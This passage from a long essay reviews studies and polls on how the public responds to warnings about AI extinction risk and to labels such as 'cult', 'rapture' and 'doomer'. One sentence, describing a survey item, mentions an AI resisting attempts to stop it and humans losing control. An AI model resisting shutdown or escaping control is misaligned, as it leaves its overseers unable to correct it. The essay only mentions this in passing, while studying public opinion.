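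Single arguments for AI risk also have small effects. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. The average estimate was 24 percent, and a real argument raised it by about 1.3 percentage points. About 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the rest didn't change them.

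One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was presented like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but the only claim in it was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and some of the answers are hard to interpret. For example, one person rated an argument four out of five for compellingness but then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Still, the dummy is a useful check that most of the larger studies lack, and its high rating suggests that people's reports of what persuades them are unreliable.

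Studies that ask people whether they have changed their minds are hard to interpret without a control group. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who argues for telling the public more about AI risk, 52 percent of those who read a three-minute article on superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. The pilot had no control group, so we don't know how many would have said the same after reading about an unrelated topic, such as music.

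All these researchers measured opinions within minutes, or at most about an hour, of the reading. If the effects faded as fast as those in Coppock's persuasion experiments, the 0.28-point increase that Hoes and Gilardi found would shrink to between 0.09 and 0.14 points after ten days.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, compared frightening and reassuring warnings about the same danger ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and one moved from a frightening message to a hopeful one.

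The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The article also raised support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most.

The results for regulation were different. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, which is why a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum attributes greater support for regulation to hope. However, the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. With roughly 300 people in each group, the study could easily have missed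 a modest difference, so the hopeful article may still be more effective.

Roniger suggests that the hopeful article did well partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work and partly because readers found it more credible. This is plausible, since someone convinced that AI could kill everyone and that no law could prevent it has little reason to support a law. But Roniger randomly assigned only the articles, not readers' views of their credibility or of how well regulation would work, so the explanation rests on correlations. Each tone also had only one article, so any other difference between the articles could explain why one did better. Roniger admits testing too many things without robust hypotheses and asks readers to interpret the results cautiously. The study received a grant from Lightspeed Grants.

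A more recent experiment also suggests that warnings can affect people's confidence in solutions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. After reading it, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

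The result on testing is weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers before and after reading, but they had no control group that read something unrelated, and they asked different questions about testing each time. If the later questions described harder problems, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The result on society is more trustworthy because people answered the same question both times.

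If warnings do lower confidence in testing, they may increase support for some safety measures more than others. A reader who doubts that tests work might prefer a pause, which would fit Roniger's finding that fear raised support for one. Roniger also noted that Republicans already perceived more risk but supported regulation less, so making them more afraid of AI may not be the most effective way to persuade them.

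### An audience that chose to listen

Most participants in these experiments were paid to read, but the audience studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose to attend a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about AI risk. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience.

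Kestin and Soares asked the audience to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after, and their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and the share who strongly agreed from 73 to 85 percent.

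Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about them before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments had no clear relation to their estimates, so the newcomers didn't raise theirs simply because they had started lower.

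Before the talk, the audience's mean answer was 50 percent, about three times the mean of 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The researchers, however, were not asked to assume that development would go unimpeded. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who left early or lost interest may have been the ones Soares failed to persuade. People who have just listened to an author may also give a higher number out of politeness, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares were also measuring the effect of their own event.

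People who want the public to worry more about AI are often involved in this research, which is a reason to trust the exact figures less. Their involvement probably does not fully explain the increases in concern, since Hoes and Gilardi found an increase in randomized experiments they designed to test a criticism of warnings about AI risk.

### Why extinction messages can raise concern and still mobilize poorly

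*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations, seems to contradict these findings. It found that messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages each and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

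The conflict mostly disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | What people answered | Comparison | Result for extinction warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | How capable AI is of causing a catastrophe | No headlines | 0.25 to 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale |
| Roniger | How high the risk is, and whether a federal agency should regulate AI | No article | Higher on both |
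| Kestin and Soares | The probability of extinction or disempowerment | The same people's earlier answers | 6 points higher |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message is most compelling and which is least | Messages on five other themes | Lowest of six |

The studies that found an increase compared a warning with no warning. Trippenbach and colleagues compared it with other messages, using a method in which some message must lose. Suppose an extinction message would persuade 5 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about jobs would persuade 12. The extinction message would work but still come last. The method measures only relative preference, and participants had no chance to sign anything, so it can't show whether any of the messages would make people act.

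People can also believe a warning without giving it much priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the early summer of 2026. Of these, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Some of them may not have meant their answer literally. Either way, convincing more people that extinction is likely would not necessarily lead many more to name AI as a top issue.

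Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages performed poorly for three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They cite earlier research for each explanation, but their message test did not measure any of them. Avoidance of death is the hardest to reconcile with the other evidence, because people who read the frightening article in Roniger's experiment were more inclined than the control group to look for more information and start a conversation about the risks. These effects were small and concerned only intentions.

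Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a historical counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public opinion and policy. They reply that many viewers then remembered the Second World War, so nuclear destruction did not seem abstract. This is a reasonable defence of the third explanation, but it weakens the first, since viewers in 1983 presumably disliked thinking about death as much as people do now.

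The results for weapons of mass destruction support the view that the messages on existential risk did poorly because they were abstract. The weapons messages were also about mass death, yet they did better and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. If a catastrophe involving such weapons counts as AI risk, some messages about AI risk did moderately well. Three messages are also a small sample of any theme. A single message about an AI therapist pulled the average for mental health well below zero, and one badly written sentence about extinction could have similarly lowered the average for existential risk.

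Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their test supports this for campaigners who have room for only one short message. They didn't test a longer message that starts with present harms and leads up to catastrophe, which Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends based on focus groups.

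### Wording, objections and trust

A label changes much less of a text than any of these messages did. The closest comparison is the main part of the experiment by Hou and colleagues, which gave 718 people explanatory articles about chatbots or recommendation systems and varied only the wording. Half the versions described the machines in human terms, saying for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the others referred to the "mechanisms" behind them. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control and confidence in testing, and was inconclusive on the other one.

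This suggests that replacing "AI safety researchers" with "doomers" might also have little effect, but the comparison is loose. Most readers probably never notice that an article describes a model as thinking, while nearly everyone notices an insult. Hou and colleagues also varied words about machines, whereas a label such as "cult" encourages readers to judge people.

Objections to a warning about AI may affect people's views more than the derogatory labels that accompany them. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument appeared with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. This is weak evidence, because the first round was small and AI Impacts did not assign participants to rounds at random. But critics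 who say "doomsday cult" usually also give a reason to doubt the warning, and that reason may have most of the effect. At Harvard, Kestin also raised objections and estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

The evidence on the effect of discrediting sources is mixed. The appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments in the AI Impacts poll. If the public gives little weight to what experts say about extinction, discrediting the experts won't change many minds. However, a reader of the poll pointed out that the argument gave a 5 percent chance of extinction as an example of expert opinion. The median respondent had started at 11 percent, so someone who trusted the experts completely might have lowered their estimate. Roniger's results suggest that trust matters, because people who found an article more credible also perceived more risk. *The Effectiveness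 of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study in the United States and the Netherlands, found that people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, so the same label might do less damage to a warning in a newspaper than to one in a YouTube video.

Voters don't necessarily agree with people who dismiss AI risk. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements about AI without naming the speakers. In one, the investor Marc Andreessen called AI possibly the best thing civilization has ever created and its development a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear". 32 percent agreed, the lowest share for any of the five speakers, and 31 percent disagreed. The statement makes several claims, so voters may have objected to the moral obligation rather than the dismissal of risk. Toscano and Stone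 work with the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws.

In the *Science Communication* experiment, too, policy support changed less than belief did. Support for regulation moved about a quarter as much as expectations of AI's effects. If the same ratio applied to labels, which is a large assumption, a label that lowered belief by 3 points would lower support for regulation by less than 1 point.

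None of these studies could detect a change in who pays attention, including the Harvard survey, which began after people had taken their seats. Only 16 of the 89 people in that survey had heard little or nothing about the arguments before, and their views changed the most. If the word "cult" mainly keeps newcomers away, it could greatly reduce the influence of a talk like Soares's without changing the opinion of anyone who attends.

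## Cult, religion and rapture

The word "cult" may keep newcomers away from warnings about AI, but that probably depends on what they take it to mean. Its target has changed over the years. The first writers to compare expectations about AI to religion were mostly mocking or analysing people who were eager for superintelligence. Critics later extended the comparison to people who think superintelligence might kill everyone.

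### From enthusiasts to doomers

"Rapture of the nerds" began as a joke in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a character in the novel calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, particularly AI, improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Christ will take believers up to heaven. A review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, describes MacLeod's phrase as dismissive and ironic. The joke is about people who hope that computers will save them from death, not about extinction.

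Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, made the comparison seriously in *Apocalyptic AI*. He identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books about robotics and AI, written by enthusiasts who were frustrated by the limits of the body and hoped to leave it behind.

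The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which Maréchal spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four all hope, in different ways, that technology will carry humanity beyond its present limits. Rationalists here are members of a community that tries to reason better, and Yudkowsky is a central figure in it. Longtermists think the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Many people who warn about AI risk are rationalists, effective altruists or longtermists, so the acronym groups them with the people racing to build superintelligence. The title of Gebru and Torres's paper, which Bjarnason cites in *AI and Esoteric Fascism*, also mentions eugenics, so the label implies bad character as well as irrationality.

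Some of Maréchal's peers in civil society told her that the acronym puts them off, and she is happy to use other terms, including "the AI cult". She says its members believe they will upload their minds, merge with AI and become a species that succeeds *Homo sapiens*. She writes that until 2025 she thought arguing with such people was a waste of time. She now thinks this was a mistake, because politicians and journalists who found the ideas too bizarre to discuss left the believers free to gain power. If she is right, ridicule can make people ignore a group they would otherwise oppose.

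### The argument from resemblance

A comparison with religion becomes an argument against AI risk when someone concludes from it that the warnings deserve less belief. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws roughly this conclusion, saying that the similarities make the warnings less of a concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

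1. Belief in AI risk shares important features with apocalyptic religion.
2. Beliefs with those features usually turn out to be false.
3. So AI risk deserves less credence than the arguments for it would otherwise suggest.

Thelot supports the claim of shared features by dividing apocalyptic stories into six stages and finding all of them in the story of superintelligence. Applying the same stages to a danger that nobody considers religious, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, would be one way to check how much this proves.

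| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | A warning about an asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | No equivalent |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies and bring superintelligence | Astronomers predict an impact |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is upended | Panic and evacuations |
| Existential risk | Superintelligence that doesn't share human values could end humanity | The impact could end humanity |
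| Intervention | Researchers work out how to give AI human values | Engineers divert the asteroid |
| Utopia | Abundance and digital life for ever | No equivalent |

Prophecy, tribulation, existential risk and intervention fit almost any serious danger that people might be able to prevent. Thelot even gives diverting an asteroid as a secular example of intervention. The distinctively religious elements are the flawed world at the start and the paradise at the end, which are close to what Geraci found among the enthusiasts. A person can fear extinction from AI without believing in either. Thelot also writes that in both stories paradise cannot arrive without the cataclysm, but this is clearly wrong about many of the people who warn of AI risk. Soares and Yudkowsky, for example, predict in the title of their book that everyone dies, which would leave nobody to enjoy a paradise.

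Critics have a better historical argument for the resemblance. Some of the people who now warn about superintelligence, including Yudkowsky, used to look forward to it. Thelot counts Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* describes many of the dangers, among the main visionaries of technological transcendence, along with Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The industry also supplies much of the religious vocabulary, and the National Catholic Reporter describes Silicon Valley's language about AI as increasingly religious. The fear of AI could therefore be an earlier faith in technology that now predicts a bad outcome. This suspicion is reasonable for people who came to AI through transhumanism, but much less plausible for Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades in ordinary computer science before they began to worry.

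The claim that such beliefs are usually false rests on their track record. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. The list still supports the claim, because many religious predictions included events that survivors could have observed, such as the arrival of a messiah, and these didn't happen either.

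It is harder to say whether AI researchers belong on the list of failed prophets. Their warnings rest on claims about how machines learn and what they might do, which other people can test or dispute, while most of those prophets relied on scripture or revelation. A physicist who said in 1940 that a single bomb might soon destroy a city would also have sounded like a prophet. Critics can reply that anyone can escape a bad track record by choosing a more flattering category, and that AI research has produced failed predictions of its own since the 1950s. Those failures were a strong reason for doubt in 2010, but the progress of the last few years has made them a much weaker one.

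The more often true warnings also sound religious, the less the resemblance should lower anyone's confidence. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks a warning of catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of being correct, and then notices that it sounds religious. If 80 percent of false warnings sound religious but only 40 percent of true ones do, the chance falls to about 11 percent. If true warnings sound religious just as often as false ones, it stays at 20 percent. The asteroid example suggests that true warnings would share most of the features, so the reduction should probably be small.

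The resemblance to religion should count for even less with people who have studied the technical arguments, because it is only indirect evidence about something they have examined directly. The best objection is that a gripping story can make weak arguments feel strong, so believers may overrate the arguments they have studied. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to people who find it comforting to conclude that nothing drastic will happen.

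A lower estimate of the risk also doesn't by itself justify Thelot's conclusion about policy, because governments prepare for many disasters that are far less likely than 11 percent. A critic could object that if a small chance of extinction justified any expense, anyone who invented a large enough catastrophe could claim public money. This objection is a good reason to demand evidence specific to AI, which the comparison with religion can't provide or refute.

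Many scholars of religion use the comparison for other purposes. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* (2026), J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen trace AI enthusiasm to what the historian David Noble called "the religion of technology". They object to warnings mainly because the image of a barely controllable "robot God" diverts attention from other problems, such as the consolidation of corporate power. They end by quoting another scholar, Monique Scheer, who says that most technologies that caused panics turned out to be "neither everything nor nothing". If that is also true of AI, enthusiasts and doomers are both wrong, because both believe that AI will soon become superintelligent. If the resemblance to religion is evidence against anything, it is evidence against that shared belief. People who use the resemblance to reassure the public about extinction should therefore also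 be sceptical of what AI companies promise their investors.

### What people hear in "cult"

Even readers new to these questions may react to the word "cult", which makes a claim about a group and how it treats its members. Travis M., a writer for Clearer Thinking, a website with tools for better reasoning, studied what leads people to think a group is a cult in *What makes something a cult?* The data came from 1,528 people who had completed an online questionnaire about a group of their choice. The analysis covered only those who chose a group they belonged to or had left. They rated the group on 15 traits and then said how much of a cult it was, from 0 to 100 percent.

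Discouraging members from seeking outside information correlated most strongly with the final rating. Making unusual predictions about the future correlated least, though the correlation was still 0.36. When Travis M. considered all the traits together, pressure to conform mattered most and unusual predictions had no statistically significant effect. People who choose to fill in a questionnaire about cults aren't typical, and outsiders may care more about strange predictions than members do. But if the public thinks in a similar way, predicting doomsday does less than most other traits to make a group seem like a cult. People who call a group a cult are accusing it of controlling and isolating its members, and a list of failed forecasts like the one in the Issues & Insights editorial is no evidence of that.

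Older surveys also suggest that calling a group a "cult" implies that its members were brainwashed into their beliefs. Richardson reports in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that 43 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen New York residents agreed that it takes brainwashing to make someone leave organized religion for a cult. In a Nevada sample of 383, 30 percent agreed with a similar statement. The surveys date from the early 1990s or before, and some people's habit of agreeing with any statement may have inflated both figures. Richardson thinks brainwashing is a poor explanation, since most new religions stay small and lose members quickly. One of them, The Family, had attracted more than 57,000 young people over 25 years but had about 3,000 adult members left.

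If listeners accept the explanation, though, it discredits an expert more thoroughly than most criticisms would. Listeners can allow for an expert's financial motive and still think the expert might be right, but they have no reason to give any weight to the opinion of someone they believe is brainwashed. Americans also seem to regard cults as a current problem. According to YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think the average person is susceptible to cult recruitment*, 45 percent think coercive or cult-like groups are more common now than in the past.

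The nearest thing to an experiment on the word "cult" is Pfeifer's *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992). Participants read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination. The accounts were identical except for the group's name, which was the Moonies (a nickname for the Unification Church), the Marines or the Catholic Church. The name significantly affected how participants rated both the indoctrination and the young man. Pfeifer also found that participants' knowledge of cults came mostly from indirect sources.

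*'Cult' rhetoric in the twenty-first century* (Thomas and Graham-Hyde, 2024) cites Pfeifer's experiment as evidence about the term "cult", but Pfeifer varied the names of real organizations. Participants who rated the Moonies differently could have been reacting to years of news stories about them. They could also have reasonably thought that the same methods are more acceptable in an army, which has to prepare recruits for war. The experiment is good evidence that a group's reputation affects how people judge its conduct, but it can't show what happens when a critic calls a group with a different reputation, or none, a "cult".

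*The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (Olson, 2006) tested reactions to the word "cult" through 2004 interviews that asked about 2,400 randomly selected Nebraskans how they would feel if a neighbour joined various groups. According to Big Think, more than 80 percent said they would be uncomfortable if the neighbour joined a cult, compared with 6.1 percent for a new Christian church. The label can't explain that whole gap, because a new Christian church is a different and more familiar kind of group. A fairer comparison is with "new religious movement", the term many scholars use for the groups that other people call cults. Thomas and Graham-Hyde note that respondents reacted more negatively to "cult" in that comparison too.

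Thomas and Graham-Hyde got similar results from a 2021 survey with over 2,000 responses. Respondents viewed "cult" negatively and were more likely to consider "new religious movement" neutral, although they used it less. One respondent defined "new religious movement" as "literally the same as a Cult". Thomas and Graham-Hyde advertised on social media, so their respondents, unlike Olson's, weren't a random sample. They were surprised by how often people connected the word "cult" with politics, health and education. In comments on the advertisements, people used the language of cults to dismiss the view that COVID-19 was dangerous and that governments had to intervene. The dispute about AI is closely parallel, because the people called a cult also warn of a danger and want governments to act. But the comments show only that people use the word this way, and the commenters may already have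 disbelieved the warnings about COVID.

The results on religious groups probably apply best to people's willingness to associate with those who warn about AI. Olson measured social distance by asking about neighbours, and social distance is close to what a person feels when deciding whether to sign a petition or attend a meeting. If AI safety groups caused even a small part of the discomfort he found, they could lose many recruits.

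Much less of this applies to belief in AI risk. Neither Pfeifer nor Olson gave participants a factual claim to assess, while a warning about AI comes with arguments and often with the name of a well-known scientist. People would weigh the label "cult" against that scientist's reputation, whereas the name "Moonies" already had a reputation of its own. In Wood's experiments on the phrase "conspiracy theory", people did have claims to assess, and the label made little or no difference.

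Support for safety measures is harder to predict, since people can favour a policy without liking those who campaign for it. But people who would tolerate a strange religion next door may be less tolerant of one whose members want to write laws. Olson's respondents were imagining a neighbour's private choice, so their answers don't show whether a demand for legislation would have made them more hostile.

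### Religious audiences

All this assumes that people find a comparison with religion unflattering, which may be wrong for some religious people. An American who expects the Rapture won't think a belief irrational just because it resembles the Rapture. They might hear "rapture story" as a sneer at Christians and feel some sympathy for the people it is aimed at. Or they might decide that AI researchers have made a counterfeit of the true religion, which they would consider worse than an ordinary mistake. A survey that combined religious and secular respondents could miss both reactions.

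Religious people don't seem to start out with unusual views on AI. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). In *Study Report*, Travis M. tested whether any of 12 traits, including age, income, politics, religiosity and spirituality, predicted a person's average concern. Only being a woman and being more spiritual had statistically significant effects large enough to matter, and all 12 traits together explained just 8 percent of the variation. Religiosity didn't predict average concern, and neither did being conservative or progressive.

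Spirituality was also the only trait with a notable link to concern about superintelligence. The correlation was weak, at 0.20, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation. It probably isn't a fluke of testing many combinations, because the reported P value was 0.0001, and a strict correction for the 192 possible correlations (12 traits by 16 problems) would require a value below about 0.00026. Religiosity had no notable link to concern about superintelligence, though more religious people were slightly more concerned than others about romantic relationships with AI and about whether AI itself might suffer.

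Nobody knows what respondents meant by "spiritual". Travis M. suggests that it may reflect an interest in moral or existential questions, but is reluctant to speculate further. The religiosity measure also records how religious people are, not what they believe, so it would not show any difference between Catholics, say, and evangelicals who expect the end times soon.

In an experiment within the study, a random half of the respondents read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the others also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text explained why an AI might resist attempts to stop it and said that losing control could end all life on earth. The longer descriptions raised average concern across the 16 problems by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Most other experiments on AI messages also found small effects. If several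 paragraphs about AI's dangers barely change people's concern, a single religious word is unlikely to change it much in a mixed audience, though it could still matter to particular believers.

Religious authorities use this language differently. Front Porch Republic's *A Much-Needed Reaction to The Dark Enlightenment* (2026) presents a papal encyclical as an answer to dreams of superintelligence. The encyclical opens with two Bible stories, one about people trying to build a tower to heaven at Babel and the other about Nehemiah's people rebuilding the wall of their city. The Pope treats Babel as a story about hubris. Maréchal and the Pope would both say that builders of superintelligence want something like the power of gods, but a Catholic hears this from the Pope as a moral judgment based on shared scripture, with no suggestion that religious ideas are foolish. Other religious readers now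 encounter the dispute in their own press, where Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* explains doomers and their opponents as rival belief systems.

People who warn about AI risk have an opportunity to reach Christians with the claim that companies are trying to build a god. The claim sounds extravagant to many secular listeners, but to a Christian it describes the familiar sin of idolatry. Some religious conservatives already support the cause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. The signatories included the conservative broadcasters Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon. They may have signed for reasons other than religion, since both also distrust large technology companies. An appeal to idolatry may also win support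 for a different policy from the one most researchers want, because someone who thinks it is sinful to build a godlike machine has no reason to accept one that passes safety tests.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has used Christian ideas to argue against AI safety measures. In 2025 he gave a series of lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world, and linked that figure to AI regulation. The Immanent Frame describes the lectures as combining the book of Revelation with the ideas of the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt and the literary critic René Girard, whose lectures Thiel attended as a Stanford student. Thiel worries that a tyrant could take over the world by promising to protect it from catastrophe.

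Unlike the labels "cult" and "rapture story", Thiel's argument doesn't depend on listeners thinking that AI is harmless or that people who expect an apocalypse are irrational. A Christian could accept that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose an international body with the power to prevent it, because they think that body would be more dangerous than AI. A poll that asked only about belief in AI risk would record no change, even if Thiel had turned that person against nearly every safety measure.

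## Doomer and other names for people who warn

By 2008, members of internet forums about peak oil were calling themselves "doomers", whereas nobody who warns of AI risk chose the name "cult". The forum members expected oil production to decline and industrial society to collapse as a result, though not all of them despaired. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian doomer, advised readers of his website to adapt their homes and consider not having children, while Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, urged fellow doomers to stay positive.

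The word later became an insult. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a man in his twenties who wears dark clothes, smokes and has stopped trying. The character was one of several mocking figures whose names rhyme with "boomer". The following year, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that the world could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and the dispute over his essay introduced the word to more people. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing, arguing that hopelessness leads to the same inaction as denial.

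Most people who warn of AI risk are not hopeless in this sense. They may think extinction is plausible, or even very likely, but few think it is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. Someone who knows the word "doomer" from climate debates or the cartoon could easily assume that they are hopeless. This misunderstanding might reduce support for safety measures without reducing belief in the risk, since people who are seen as fatalists make poor advocates for a policy.

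### How the word reached AI

"Doomer" probably entered the AI debate because of "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The shorthand seems to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for rationalists, and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. "Doomer" was a natural name for someone with a high p(doom), but people never agreed on how high it had to be. A rationalist who asked guests at a party to define an AI doomer got several different answers. Some staff at AI safety organizations in Berkeley used the word among themselves as a neutral description, while on Twitter it came mostly from people who dismissed warnings about AI.

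Some people called "doomers" have adopted the word. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*, billed a 2025 conversation with Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, as Vitalik against an "AI doomer", meaning himself. One reason to reclaim the word is that the alternatives also have problems. "AI safety" includes work on dangers far short of extinction, and Yudkowsky's proposed replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. "AI pessimist" would include critics such as Gebru, who expects AI to do great harm but scorns the extinction scenario.

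Rationalists who dislike "doomer" object that it turns a belief into an identity, which makes it harder for people to lower their estimate of the risk when new evidence arrives. They worry mainly about clear thinking, but the label could also hurt recruitment, since a newcomer who merely thinks the risk deserves attention may not want to join a group with that name. No experiment seems to have tested whether reclaiming the word makes it less off-putting.

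### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported in August 2025 that David Sacks believed humans were still in control of AI. By November, Sacks had gone from disagreeing about the technology to attacking an alleged organization, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. According to Roytburg, Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, who she says have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. As evidence of the money's influence, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

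The donors and much of the spending are real, but they don't explain public distrust very well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that for a decade the money went mainly towards persuading elite institutions, and that the effort to reach the public is recent. As Adelstein told Roytburg, most people also worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, whereas these donors are best known for funding work on other dangers. China and the United States also differ in many ways besides their philanthropy. Sacks's theory more plausibly explains why AI risk got a hearing in universities and government.

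The phrase also changes the accusation, because the cartoon doomer has given up, while Sacks's doomers are rich, organized and busy. The two descriptions can't both be right, since people who had given up would not spend a billion dollars on prevention.

Journalists and executives have since stretched the word further. In January, Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do humanity more harm than good, which would cover many people who have never thought about extinction. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. His use of the word implies that doomers are dangerous as well as pessimistic.

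### Alarmists, Luddites and effective altruists

Other names for people who warn about AI imply different faults. "Alarmist" implies exaggeration, so someone called an alarmist can reply with evidence about the size of the danger. "Luddite" comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s and implies hostility to technology in general. It is an odd description of Hinton or anyone else who has spent a career building AI. "Doomer" implies a gloomy temperament, which is harder to refute because offering more evidence of danger makes the person sound gloomier. People who dismiss AI risk complain in turn that campaigners call them "AI risk deniers", which classes them with people who reject climate science.

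"Effective altruist" differs from all of these because the people it describes chose it. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the movement, and its name still sounds like praise to anyone who hasn't heard of the movement. When Roytburg raised the accusation that it had become a quasi-religion, Adelstein drew on the name's flattering meaning, laughing that a cult devoted to "doing altruism effectively and saving 50,000 lives a year" would be "some cult".

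Whether "effective altruist" works as an insult depends on what the audience already knows. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". Elsewhere, the usual response is "Who are you guys?", according to Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety.

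### Disliking the activist

These names describe the sort of person who worries about AI, not how AI works, so any effect should mainly be to make people reluctant to be associated with that group.

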